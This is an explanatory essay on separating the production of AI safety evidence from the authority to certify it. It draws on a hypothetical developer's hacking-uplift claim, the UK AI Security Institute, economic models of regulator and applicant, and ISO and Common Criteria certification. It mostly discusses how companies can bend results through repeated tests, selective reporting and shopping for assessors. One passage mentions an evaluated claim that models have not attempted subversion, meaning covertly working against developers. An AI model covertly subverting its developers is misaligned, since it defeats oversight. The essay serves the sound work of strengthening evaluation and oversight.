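# Separating the evidence for AI safety claims from the authority to certify them

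## The jobs of testing, reporting and deciding

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test their models before release. Private research groups and a few government institutes also test some of them. At present, the company that built a model usually decides whether the results are good enough to release it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies pick. This is slightly overstated, because the British government has an institute that designs its own tests, though it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

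Separating evidence from certification means giving the testing and the deciding to different people. Following one release from start to finish helps show what there is to separate.

### One release, from claim to permission

Brackwater, an invented AI company, claims that its finished model gives novices no substantial help in breaking into a company's computer network. A safety claim is a statement about a system's risk that someone can check. Brackwater's statement can't be checked yet because it doesn't specify who counts as a novice, what the help is compared with, how much help is substantial, or whether the model's safeguards are on or off.

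Suppose Brackwater's staff settle on this claim: when people with no security training get eight hours to break into a practice copy of an office network, those who have the version of the model that customers will get succeed at most 5 percentage points more often than those who have only a search engine. Somebody could now show the claim to be false. Real claims can be shorter and still checkable. In November 2026 OpenAI engaged Apollo Research, an evaluation group, to assess four of them, and the blogger thezvi reproduces the list in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developers' intentions) during internal use.

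Evaluations are tests or studies that produce results but not decisions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), describes methods that range from cheap to expensive. At the cheap end, the institute asks a model a large set of questions and has a second model grade the answers against rubrics that experts wrote. It also gives models software tools and sets them "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer. Red-teamers, who are experts in the field, try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have existing tools such as internet search.

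Only the uplift study measures what Brackwater claimed. A company in a hurry will want to skip it, because the institute allows one to two weeks for a round of automated tests, including reporting, but several weeks for its most thorough tier. The institute writes down its methods, its scoring rules and the general form of its headline statements before it starts testing a model, to keep deadlines from lowering the quality of the work.

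Brackwater's testers then write up what they found. Their results count as evidence only with a record of how the testers got them, who the testers were and which version of the model they tested. If a filter blocks every request for help with an attack, the model will get a low score, even though it may be quite able to help once somebody gets round the filter. Readers therefore need to know whether the filter was on. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to publish enough for readers to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly.

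A reviewer compares the report with the claim. The reviewer can use the questions in Stanford HAI's 2025 brief for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? The reviewer may conclude that the claim holds or that it fails, but often the evidence will leave it unresolved. If the reviewer also sees the company's non-public records and checks its claims and practices against a stated standard, the job is an audit.

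The two remaining jobs are certification and admission. Certification is a formal statement that a claim meets a stated standard, made by a body with the authority to make it. Admission is permission to release the model, use it or move it to the next stage. An admission gate is the point where fixed rules determine, from the evidence, whether to admit or refuse the model. Some gates deny by default, which means they refuse admission unless someone has shown that every required condition holds. A waiver is a recorded decision by the person in charge to let a model through although a condition is unmet. At Brackwater, that person could be the chief executive.

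### Score, finding, certificate, permission

Suppose Brackwater skips the uplift study. On the automated tests, its model completes 6 of 40 hacking tasks (15%) by itself, while professional security testers complete 30 (75%). The model's score is accurate. Brackwater's staff conclude that a model so far below the professionals can't help a beginner much, and they announce that the claim holds.

It does not follow. The claim concerns a difference between two groups of people:

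uplift = P(success | novice with the model) − P(success | novice with a search engine)

The automated tests instead measured P(success | model alone). A beginner may manage most steps of an attack from public guides but get stuck on one error message. A model that can explain the message may be enough to help him finish, even if it could not carry out the whole attack itself. If 10 in 100 novices break in with a search engine and 28 in 100 with the model, the uplift is 18 percentage points, far above Brackwater's limit of 5, while the model's own score is still 15%. A model with a high score can also provide little uplift if beginners cannot follow its advice.

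The British institute faced this gap in its first months. Together with Trail of Bits, a security firm, the AI Safety Institute (2024) broke a cyber-attack down into separate tasks and scored language models on each against the performance of experts. It concluded only that there "may be a limited number of tasks" in which the models could make a novice more capable, and it disclosed that it had no baseline of people working without a model. That conclusion was about as strong as the scores allowed, since they could not have supported a finding of either "substantial help" or "no substantial help". In related work, the institute saw models coach users in ways that web search could not, but also make mistakes so often that they might leave a novice worse off.

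An accurate score can fail to support a claim for reasons other than a missing baseline. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. It also warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, partly because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a respected science benchmark. Companies cite their models' results on it as proof of general "reasoning", which is much broader than answering a set of science questions.

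A finding is a judgement that somebody has to make about what the scores show. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, traces how OpenAI made this judgement in its published safety report on GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI had set its thresholds for persuasive ability in advance. The model's voice mode came out as low risk, its text mode "marginally" crossed into medium, and the overall rating on the scorecard was "Medium". A different rule for combining the two modes might have produced a "Low" rating from the same data. OpenAI's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities also leave room for judgement. Staff compile the test results into a report for an internal advisory group, and the decision that a model has reached a threshold rests on a judgement of all the evidence and of how robust the methods were.

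A certificate gives a finding standing. Two laboratories can reach the same finding about Brackwater's model when only one of them has the authority to certify it. Certification also requires criteria fixed in advance. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), adopts a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met such criteria. NTIA infers that a system cannot be certified without an independent evaluation first. That definition makes "self-certification" nearly a contradiction, but the term is commonly used when the party that makes a claim also certifies it.

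Permission to release a model is a separate decision, because whoever grants it has to weigh things that no single claim covers. Brackwater's claim about hacking could be true even if the model is very good at fraud, and if the claim is false, releasing the model to a few vetted security firms might still be sensible. A government can tie permission to the certificate by making certification mandatory before release, which NTIA describes as a form of licensing. Some respondents to NTIA's consultation wanted this for the riskiest general-purpose models, and OpenAI supported licences for future models of that kind. Others objected that licensing would protect large companies from new competitors, or that it would delay corrections to products already in use. NTIA thought it impractical to require certificates for all AI systems, given how many products will contain one. These objections concern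 whether the law should make permission depend on the certificate, not whether the two are distinct.

### Who holds each job

Standards bodies sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product, as Brackwater does when its staff run the tests. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with a user's interest checks it, such as a hospital that tries out Brackwater's model before buying it. Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers not builders* says that buyers may take government testing as reassurance but still have to do their own checks. A third-party assessor is independent of both the maker and the customer.

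An evaluator that Brackwater chooses and pays is usually called a third party, but the label overstates its independence. The evaluator has a conflict of interest, a tie that gives it a reason to favour one result, because it presumably wants Brackwater to hire it again. Accreditation, the formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial, is one common way to address this problem.

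Four arrangements, some in use and some only proposed, divide the work as follows. In all of them the developer states the claim.

| Arrangement | Runs the tests | Reports the evidence | Reviews it | Certifies the claim | Admits the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Outside evaluator hired by the developer | Evaluator, usually alongside the developer | Evaluator, on terms agreed with the developer | Developer | Developer, or nobody | Developer |
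| Licensed private certifier | Developer, certifier or a separate laboratory | Whoever ran the tests | Certifier | Certifier | Developer, or a regulator where the law demands a certificate |
| Public authority | Developer, or laboratories that the authority runs or recognises | Whoever ran the tests | Authority | Authority | Authority |

When a developer hires an outside evaluator, the evaluator takes over some of the testing and reporting, but the developer still makes the decision. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with Apollo Research and three other groups follow this arrangement, although these evaluators are embedded, meaning that they work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems.

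Private certifiers for advanced AI are mostly an idea so far. Policy writers use the term "independent verification organisation" for a private body, recognised or licensed by a government, that checks AI developers against a standard. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers under government supervision. A body that tests models would not necessarily issue certificates or have the power to stop a release.

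Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a larger role for government. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline for legislation that he published on 30 November 2026 combines independent safety testing with a government power to block models deemed unsafe. The developer would no longer have the final decision, shown in the last column of the table. Anthropic is one of the companies the proposal would bind.

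### The UK institute's position on certification

The AI Security Institute fits none of the four arrangements. It is a public body that runs its own tests but does not certify or admit systems. In February 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", was not a regulator, and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. It called itself a "secondary check".

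*Early lessons*, which the institute published before it changed its name, gives the scientific reason. The institute felt that "the science is too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function". It could not claim to draw out anything near the full ability that a determined attacker might get from a model, and it did not know how far quick tests could stand in for slow ones. Developers and evaluators also had not agreed on the thresholds at which a result became unacceptable.

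In this statement, the institute used "certification" to mean confident assurance that a particular system is safe. A certificate that one precise claim meets one stated standard, such as Brackwater's 5-point limit, needs much less scientific support, and the institute did not rule it out. It also thought independent evaluations were valuable in the meantime, as a check on what companies say about their own models.

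The science of testing has advanced somewhat since 2024, when the institute saw "virtually no established standards of best practice" in the field. By July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, had published a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Agreement on how to run a test still leaves open which result is good enough, and the network's members still consider much unsettled, as the title of the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* suggests. Institutes in different countries also use different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained about the mismatch between the British institute and its US counterpart, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute*, and some critics conclude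 that nobody can declare a model safe or unsafe on this basis.

The AI Security Institute's role has hardly changed. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government says the testing "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decisions with the companies. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (August 2026) states that the institute does not approve or ban models.

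The institute would need authority as well as better science to become a certifier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but note that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It works under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review. A minister said in October 2026 that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A certifier that depends on the goodwill of the companies it certifies would be in a weak position to refuse certification to one of them.

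On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the pace of AI development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This passage concerns methods for making models safe, whereas the earlier statement concerned methods for testing them. The letter makes a general certificate of safety harder to imagine, because developers may not know how to build a model that would pass even a perfect test.

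In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham calls for independent experts to check that developers are managing the risks, and offers companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards for the G20 countries to discuss. The announcement does not name anyone to certify that a developer has met those standards.

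## Why those who produce the evidence should not decide what it proves

When nobody else certifies a safety claim, the developer usually does. This is a problem even if the developer doesn't lie, because a company can publish only accurate numbers and still pass a model that fails the company's own standard. Whoever runs the tests makes many small choices about them, and a company that profits from a pass has a reason to make each choice in its own favour.

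### Bending a result without falsifying data

Suppose that 10% of novices break in with a search engine and 28% with Brackwater's model. The true uplift is then 18 percentage points, not the 5 or fewer that the company claims. Brackwater can only estimate the uplift from a sample of people, so its estimate can be wrong by chance. In a single study with 48 people in each group, the measured uplift will be 5 points or less about 5% of the time, and this unsafe model will pass.

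The simplest way to improve those odds is to repeat the study. If Brackwater runs it ten times with new participants, the chance that the model fails all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of at least one pass is the remainder:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Brackwater can publish the pass without reporting the failures, and readers couldn't tell the published study from one that Brackwater ran only once. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If Brackwater reused the same participants, chance would affect each attempt in similar ways, so repeating the study would help it less.

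Selective reporting works in much the same way, but within one round of testing. Brackwater could measure uplift for attacks on office networks, email accounts and payment systems, then publish only the results under 5 points.

Brackwater could also stop the test early if the results look good. Suppose it plans for 48 people in each group but checks the numbers after the first 20. With so few people, the measured difference will be 5 points or less about 19% of the time. If Brackwater stops there when the result is good and continues when it is bad, the unsafe model has at least a 19% chance of passing, instead of the planned 5%.

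An outside assessor doesn't solve the problem if Brackwater picks the assessor. If three honest assessors each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting the claim, Brackwater can ask all three, with a 14% chance of getting at least one favourable opinion, and use the opinion it likes. If Brackwater knows that some assessors are lenient, it needs to ask only one of them, much as a bond issuer can choose among rating agencies. And if Brackwater can move the threshold after seeing the results, it can ensure that the claim passes, for example by measuring 18 points and then announcing that "substantial help" begins at 20.

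Repeated private testing has already happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site had an undisclosed policy of letting a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points.

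Arena scores measure what visitors like, not safety. Some of the gain from choosing among different versions may be real, because some versions are better than others. Most of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said that Cohere had submitted its own private versions to measure the effect. Their main recommendation is that the site publish every score permanently.

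Even a decider who knows that companies do these things will find it hard to discount their results properly. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants played researchers, who could choose their samples strategically to win approval, and others played the evaluators who could grant it. The researchers behaved as game theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from the predictions. Researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

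### When a failing product is worth testing

How tempting a lucky pass is depends on what it is worth. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, work this out for a drug company and a regulator. The company knows that its drug does not work. A trial costs $10 million, and approval would bring in $1 billion. Let C be the cost of the test, R the value of approval, and p the false-approval rate, which is the chance that the regulator approves a product that fails the standard. Then:

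expected gain from applying = p × R − C

The company gains on average whenever p is greater than C/R, so the regulator has to keep p at or below C/R to remove the temptation. In this example C/R is 1%. At a false-approval rate of 5%, the company can expect to gain 0.05 × $1 billion − $10 million = $40 million by testing a drug it knows is useless. At 0.5%, it would lose $5 million on average. If approval were worth only $100 million, C/R would be 10%, and the 5% test would be strict enough.

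A regulator needs this deterrent because many bad applications will pass a test if enough are submitted. Bates and colleagues suppose that there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one and that effective drugs pass 80% of the time. If all companies apply and the false-approval rate is 5%, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

The deterrent works only if the applicant has no control over p, the chance that a useless product passes. A company that certifies its own product can make p whatever it likes. Unreported attempts also raise p. If one $10 million payment covered ten unreported attempts at a test that a useless product has a 5% chance of passing each time, p would be about 40% and the expected gain from a useless product would be about $391 million.

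The same researchers apply their formula to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for approving drugs. They assume that trials cost $50 million in total and that approval is worth $10 billion. If the FDA requires success in two separate trials, a company that submits a placebo loses $44 million on average. If success in either of two trials is enough, the company gains $444 million on average. The second rule is more lenient than the FDA's usual practice, but the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not.

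The model rests on several assumptions:

- The developer knows whether its product meets the standard, while the regulator has no prior information about it.
- The developer pays for the test.
- The developer wants to maximise its expected profit. If it dislikes risk, the rule still deters it from submitting a bad product, but it may also decline to submit a good one.
- The developer takes no hidden action that affects the result.

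The assumption about knowledge is doubtful for AI, because developers often don't know what their models can do. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 90% chance of not meeting the standard. Even if the false-approval rate is 1%, and a model that meets the standard has an 80% chance of being approved, the developer expects to gain (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8) × $1 billion − $10 million = $79 million. The C/R rule therefore deters developers who know their models don't meet the standard, but not those who are unsure and hope they do.

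The assumption about hidden actions rules out all of Brackwater's tricks, as well as swapping the product after the test. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard was the one customers could use. For the formula to hold in practice, p has to be the true rate of false approvals after all such manipulation.

Companies are harder to deter from repeating a test when each run is cheap. If every attempt costs the full $10 million, a false-approval rate below 1% deters repeats too, because each one loses money on average. But once a company has built an automated test for an AI model, running it again costs little. If another run costs $10,000 and approval is still worth $1 billion, C/R falls to 0.001%, and few tests of AI systems could keep their false-approval rate below that.

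Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, offer a way round this. In their version, the company pays once to enter, then collects data for as long as it likes. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, which starts at 1 and rises or falls with each result. The score is designed so that, for a failing product, its expected value never exceeds 1, whatever rule the company uses to decide when to stop. A failing product therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching a score of 100. If entry costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a regulator who approves only at 100 leaves a company with a failing product no expected profit.

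This solves the problem of stopping when results look good, but only if every result goes into the score. If a company can secretly discard a bad run and reset the score to 1 without paying again, ten runs could raise a failing product's chance of approval from 1% to almost 10%.

The regulator also has to announce the rule before the company decides whether to apply. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) describes a game in which the regulator declares the test, the company opts in or out, and the regulator then approves or denies the proposal. A company that expects the threshold to change later has less reason to opt out.

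### Who controls the research and who controls approval

Separation has costs too, and Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, show when they matter. In their model a company pays for research and gains from approval whether its product is good or bad. An evaluator gains from approving good products and loses from approving bad ones. Henry and Ottaviani compare three rules, which they connect with successive stages of US drug regulation:

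- **Single request.** The company decides when to stop the research and asks for approval once. The evaluator can only accept or reject.
- **Send-back.** The evaluator can ask for more research, but cannot commit in advance to a standard of evidence.
- **Fixed standard.** The evaluator commits to a standard before the research starts.

An example shows what the company gains from deciding when to stop testing. Suppose 45 out of 100 products are good, and a bad product does nine times as much harm as a good one does good. The evaluator should approve a product only if it is at least 90% sure the product is good. If research is free and causes no delay, a company under the single-request rule will test until the evidence makes the evaluator exactly 90% sure, and then apply. The evaluator will approve all 45 good products and 5 bad ones. The harm from the 5 cancels the benefit from the 45, so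 the evaluator gains nothing from the research on average. Under a fixed standard, the evaluator would require near certainty and approve only the good products.

The ranking can change when research is expensive. Because the evaluator doesn't pay for the research, it demands more than it would if it did. The company gives up on products when early results are poor, including some good ones. This happens under all three rules, but least under the single-request rule, where the company needs less evidence to win approval. Henry and Ottaviani find that the single-request rule is best for society when research costs more than a certain amount. Delay can have the same effect if people badly need the product.

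Their measure of what is best for society counts the company's profit alongside the evaluator's gains and losses. People who care less about the profit, or who think the evaluator overlooks harm to outsiders, would presumably accept more expensive research before preferring the single-request rule.

The result does not support self-certification, since the evaluator makes the final decision under all three rules. If the company in this model could approve its own product, it would do so immediately, without any research, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Real companies have reputations to protect and may be liable for harm, which gives them some reason to test, though not necessarily enough.

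Both sides always do at least as well under the fixed standard as under the send-back rule. An evaluator that commits in advance chooses a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise insist on, and the company responds by continuing its research longer. For AI, this suggests that whoever certifies a claim should publish the threshold before testing starts and avoid making it needlessly strict.

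Henry and Ottaviani assume that the company reports truthfully and that research results are public. They note that private results would lead to the same outcome only if the company could prove what it had found and the evaluator could see how long the research had lasted. Without knowing how long it lasted, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is seeing all the results or a favourable selection.

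### Authority in name only

The main objection to separation is that it may change only who signs the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The paper is about organisations such as companies, where a superior can overrule a subordinate but often knows less about the matter.

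In their model, the superior and the subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth pursuing. If the superior succeeds, she picks her favourite. If she learns nothing, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, as long as their interests overlap enough that the proposal is better on average than doing nothing. If the superior succeeds 20% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, the subordinate's proposal goes through in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, even though the superior has the formal right to decide all of them.

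Similarly, a public authority that receives only Brackwater's summary of its own tests could refuse permission, but it would have no independent grounds for doing so.

Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that shift real authority towards the subordinate. One is overload, since a superior who oversees many people has less time to investigate each proposal. Another is urgency. The superior checks a proposal less carefully when the product will soon be obsolete, and in some cases she does best not to check at all. A subordinate may therefore gain by waiting to submit a proposal that the superior would dislike. An AI company could do this by handing over its evidence a few days before a planned launch, because even the British institute's quicker round of automated tests takes one to two weeks. Dividing authority among several superiors can also help the subordinate, by letting him play them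 off against each other.

In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which an uninformed superior does not have to give in. One of the possible projects would cause her a loss, so she can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the proposal is a different one. This works only with what they call hard information, which the recipient can verify. A statement by Brackwater that its tests found nothing worrying does not qualify. Complete test records come closer, especially if the authority can rerun some of the tests on the same version of the model.

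The decider therefore needs more than the right to refuse. It needs a record of every attempt, including the failures, which is easiest to get by making the company register each study before it begins. It must be able to demand further tests or run its own, and to choose the assessor or have someone other than the company choose. It also needs enough staff and time to examine the evidence, and the power to delay a launch while it does so. If refusal is politically or commercially unthinkable, the company's proposal will go through regardless of the evidence.

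In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer checking by a superior makes a subordinate put less effort into gathering information, because he expects to be overruled. He may also keep preliminary information to himself if their interests are far apart. By analogy, an AI company might look less hard for dangers in its own model if every discovery could block a release.

They contrast this with cases such as tax evasion, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrongdoing and closer checking makes people behave better. Brackwater's 5-point limit is closer to the tax case, so strict checking of that claim should do little to discourage the company from investigating. The problem is more likely to affect the search for dangers that nobody has yet written into a standard, which is where the decider most needs researchers who do not answer to the company.

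## How product certification divides testing from the decision

Makers of electrical equipment, smart cards and network hardware already submit products to outside bodies that separate testing from the certification decision. Many of these bodies follow a family of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

### From selection to attestation

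The basic vocabulary is in ISO/IEC 17000, where ISO (2020) groups the work into five functions. For Brackwater's claim that its model gives novices an uplift of at most 5 percentage points, the functions would look like this:

1. Selection: someone chooses what to examine, including the version of the model and the participants.
2. Determination: testers run the study and measure the uplift.
3. Review: someone considers whether those choices and tests were adequate for judging the claim.
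4. Decision: someone concludes that the evidence does or does not demonstrate that the uplift stays within the limit.
5. Attestation: someone issues a statement that it does.

The certification decision depends on what the evidence demonstrates, so a study too small to settle the question leads to refusal, just as a bad result does.

ISO calls the final statement a "certification" only when a third party issues it, and a "declaration" when a maker issues it about its own product. If Brackwater hires an outside group but controls its work, ISO still classifies that work as first-party, as if Brackwater's own staff had done it.

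### Who may take the decision

ISO/IEC 17065 sets the rules for organisations that certify products, processes and services. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), from the IEC's certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the requirements of the 2012 edition. The certifier must assign at least one person to review the evaluation results and at least one to make the certification decision. The same person may do both, but nobody who took part in the evaluation may do either. According to ERA's *Evaluation*, the standard uses "evaluation" to mean both selection and determination, so the people who chose the sample are excluded too. The certifier can outsource tests but must keep authority over the decision.

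This rule only requires different people, so a single company can employ both the testers and the person who judges their work, and the two may share a manager who wants to keep the client. Other clauses address that risk. The certifier may not design, make or maintain the products it certifies, or sell consultancy to its clients. Anyone who has advised on a product must wait, often for two years, before reviewing it or deciding whether to certify it. The certifier must also have a mechanism, such as a committee, that gives interested parties balanced representation and watches for commercial pressure. The committee can go to the authorities if top management ignores it.

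European Accreditation's *Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021) says that certified companies can't sit on the committee that grants certificates, even for the sake of balance, because that would be a direct conflict of interest. Balance is required only in the mechanism that safeguards impartiality. On this reading, an industry body that certified AI models could take advice from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but could not give their staff a vote on certificates.

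When a product fails, the certifier tells the client about every failure, the client can make corrections, and the testers then repeat the relevant work. The standard sets no limit on the number of rounds, but the certifier must document the results of all evaluation activities before the review. The reviewer should therefore see the failures as well as the final pass.

That protection doesn't cover tests that the company ran before it applied. Some schemes, the sets of rules for certifying particular kinds of product, place the whole evaluation before the application. ANAB, a US accreditation body, explains that the clause on evaluation then doesn't apply to the certifier. Unless the scheme forbade it, Brackwater could run its uplift study ten times and apply with the only run that passed. A new edition of ISO/IEC 17065 is being prepared, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public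 comments on the final draft until 28 October 2026.

### Who checks the testers

ISO/IEC 17065 requires tests to meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, and inspections to meet those of ISO/IEC 17020. A laboratory measures a characteristic by a set procedure, while an inspector may also use professional judgement to decide whether something meets a general requirement. Automated testing of an AI model is closer to laboratory work, and red-teaming is probably closer to inspection.

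The testers do not have to be independent of the client. A certifier can use the client's own laboratory if the certifier manages the work so as to give confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. This matters for AI because some tests may be practical only on the developer's own computers.

ISO defines independence as freedom from another party's control, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator that belongs to no AI company is independent, but it may not be impartial if it hopes for repeat business from one. The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 now requires every inspection body to be impartial, while independence comes in grades, as CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) explains. According to European Accreditation's *publication of the new international standards*, the new edition replaces the three earlier grades (A, B and C)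 with Type A, which is independent, and Type non-A. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* gives inspection bodies three years to move to the new edition.

The bodies that accredit laboratories, inspectors and certifiers check one another against ISO/IEC 17011. IAF (2025), then the international forum for accreditation, described this peer evaluation as the basis of confidence in the system. No higher body checks these peers, who share an interest in the reputation of accreditation. An accreditor assesses whether a laboratory can do a kind of test properly, which is different from repeating the test on a particular product.

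### A router goes through Common Criteria

Common Criteria, or ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes the process from experience evaluating network and server products at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. A company that wants to sell a router for US national security systems generally needs this certification.

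The company starts by writing a Security Target, which specifies the part of the product that the laboratory will examine and lists the security claims for it. The laboratory will test only those claims. Many kinds of product have a Protection Profile, a standard list of requirements. The US scheme requires the Security Target to match the profile exactly, so the company can't drop a requirement that its router fails.

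An accredited private laboratory, chosen and paid by the company, then evaluates the router. Its evaluators set up the router according to the company's instructions, because the certificate will apply only to the configuration those instructions produce. They then run the tests the profile prescribes. If the Security Target lists twelve encryption options, they test each one separately and may find that only nine work. They also present deliberately broken credentials to see whether the router rejects them for the right reason.

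They finish with a vulnerability analysis. For products under these profiles, they search public sources for known weaknesses and try the attacks the search suggests, as an attacker with limited time and standard equipment might. The whole evaluation can take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The laboratory writes up its verdicts and evidence in an Evaluation Technical Report for the national scheme, which in the United States is a government body. The scheme's reviewers examine the report and may send back questions. If they are satisfied, the scheme issues the certificate and publishes a shorter certification report alongside the Security Target. The technical report stays confidential. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates.

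The certificate covers one version of the router in one configuration, assessed against the claims in its Security Target. It does not guarantee that the router is free of vulnerabilities, or cover features outside the boundary or the next software update. Patel notes that a product can receive a certificate even if nobody examined the features its customers use most.

The United States and Canada divide the work similarly for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data. Under the FIPS 140-3 standard, the vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and a programme run by the two governments reviews the report and decides whether to validate the module. The vendor has less influence over the claim than under Common Criteria, because the standard lists the requirements for each of four security levels.

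The US Common Criteria scheme also requires government certificates for the encryption algorithms in a product, wherever a validation programme exists for them. If the router's certificate is for a different processor or predates the latest patch, the evaluation stops, and the laboratory can't substitute its own tests.

### Where the chain breaks

The laboratory's customer is the company whose product it tests. This probably matters less for the prescribed tests, where evaluators follow steps set out in the profile, than for vulnerability analysis, because nobody can write instructions for finding an unknown flaw. How hard evaluators look depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time, and Patel suspects that commercial pressure also affects it. In one case, researchers defeated a certified device for entering bank-card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip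 onto an internal wire. This shows that the analysis was shallow, but not that commercial pressure was the cause. Studies of client-paid auditors in other industries test the effect of that pressure more directly. If Patel is right, an AI developer's choice of evaluator will affect red-teaming more than scripted tests.

A narrow claim can make a certificate nearly worthless without anyone breaking a rule. The router company could leave remote management outside the boundary, or state that a customer's directory service handles logins, which turns a security function into an assumption. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of a certified version of Windows whose evaluation assumed a well-managed, non-hostile community of users. Certifiers can object to such claims, and the revision history of one published Security Target records that the vendor widened the boundary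 in response to the certifier's comments. Certifiers are in a stronger position under the US scheme because the profile sets a minimum that the vendor did not write. No comparable profile would stop Brackwater from certifying its 5-point limit for office networks and leaving out payment systems.

Products also change after certification. When the router company ships a security patch, its customers can either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known security hole. ISO/IEC 17065 requires clients to tell the certifier promptly about changes that may affect conformity, and the certifier then decides which certification steps to repeat. Common Criteria has a quicker process for minor changes, called a maintenance update, but Patel finds that it is still much slower than attackers.

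Janovsky and colleagues matched Common Criteria certificates to the US government's public database of software vulnerabilities. They linked at least one vulnerability to 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7%). About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The rest were already public, but some of those products may have contained the fix, because the matching ignored small differences in version number. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 89% of the product matches were correct. The true share of affected products is probably higher than 5 to 7%, because the method misses some matches and smart card makers rarely report to this database.

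The same researchers looked at 25 maintenance updates for products in which vulnerabilities had come to light after certification. One update fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public since before the original certification, three years earlier. Another only changed the instructions so that a vulnerable feature would stay switched off. Several vendors argued that the flaw was outside the certified boundary, and gave their reasons in a report the public can't see.

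Products evaluated at higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. The correlation between assurance level and severity was −0.28, where −1 would mean that severity always falls as the level rises. The correlation between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. These figures exclude smart cards, and they may partly reflect the kinds of product that seek the higher levels.

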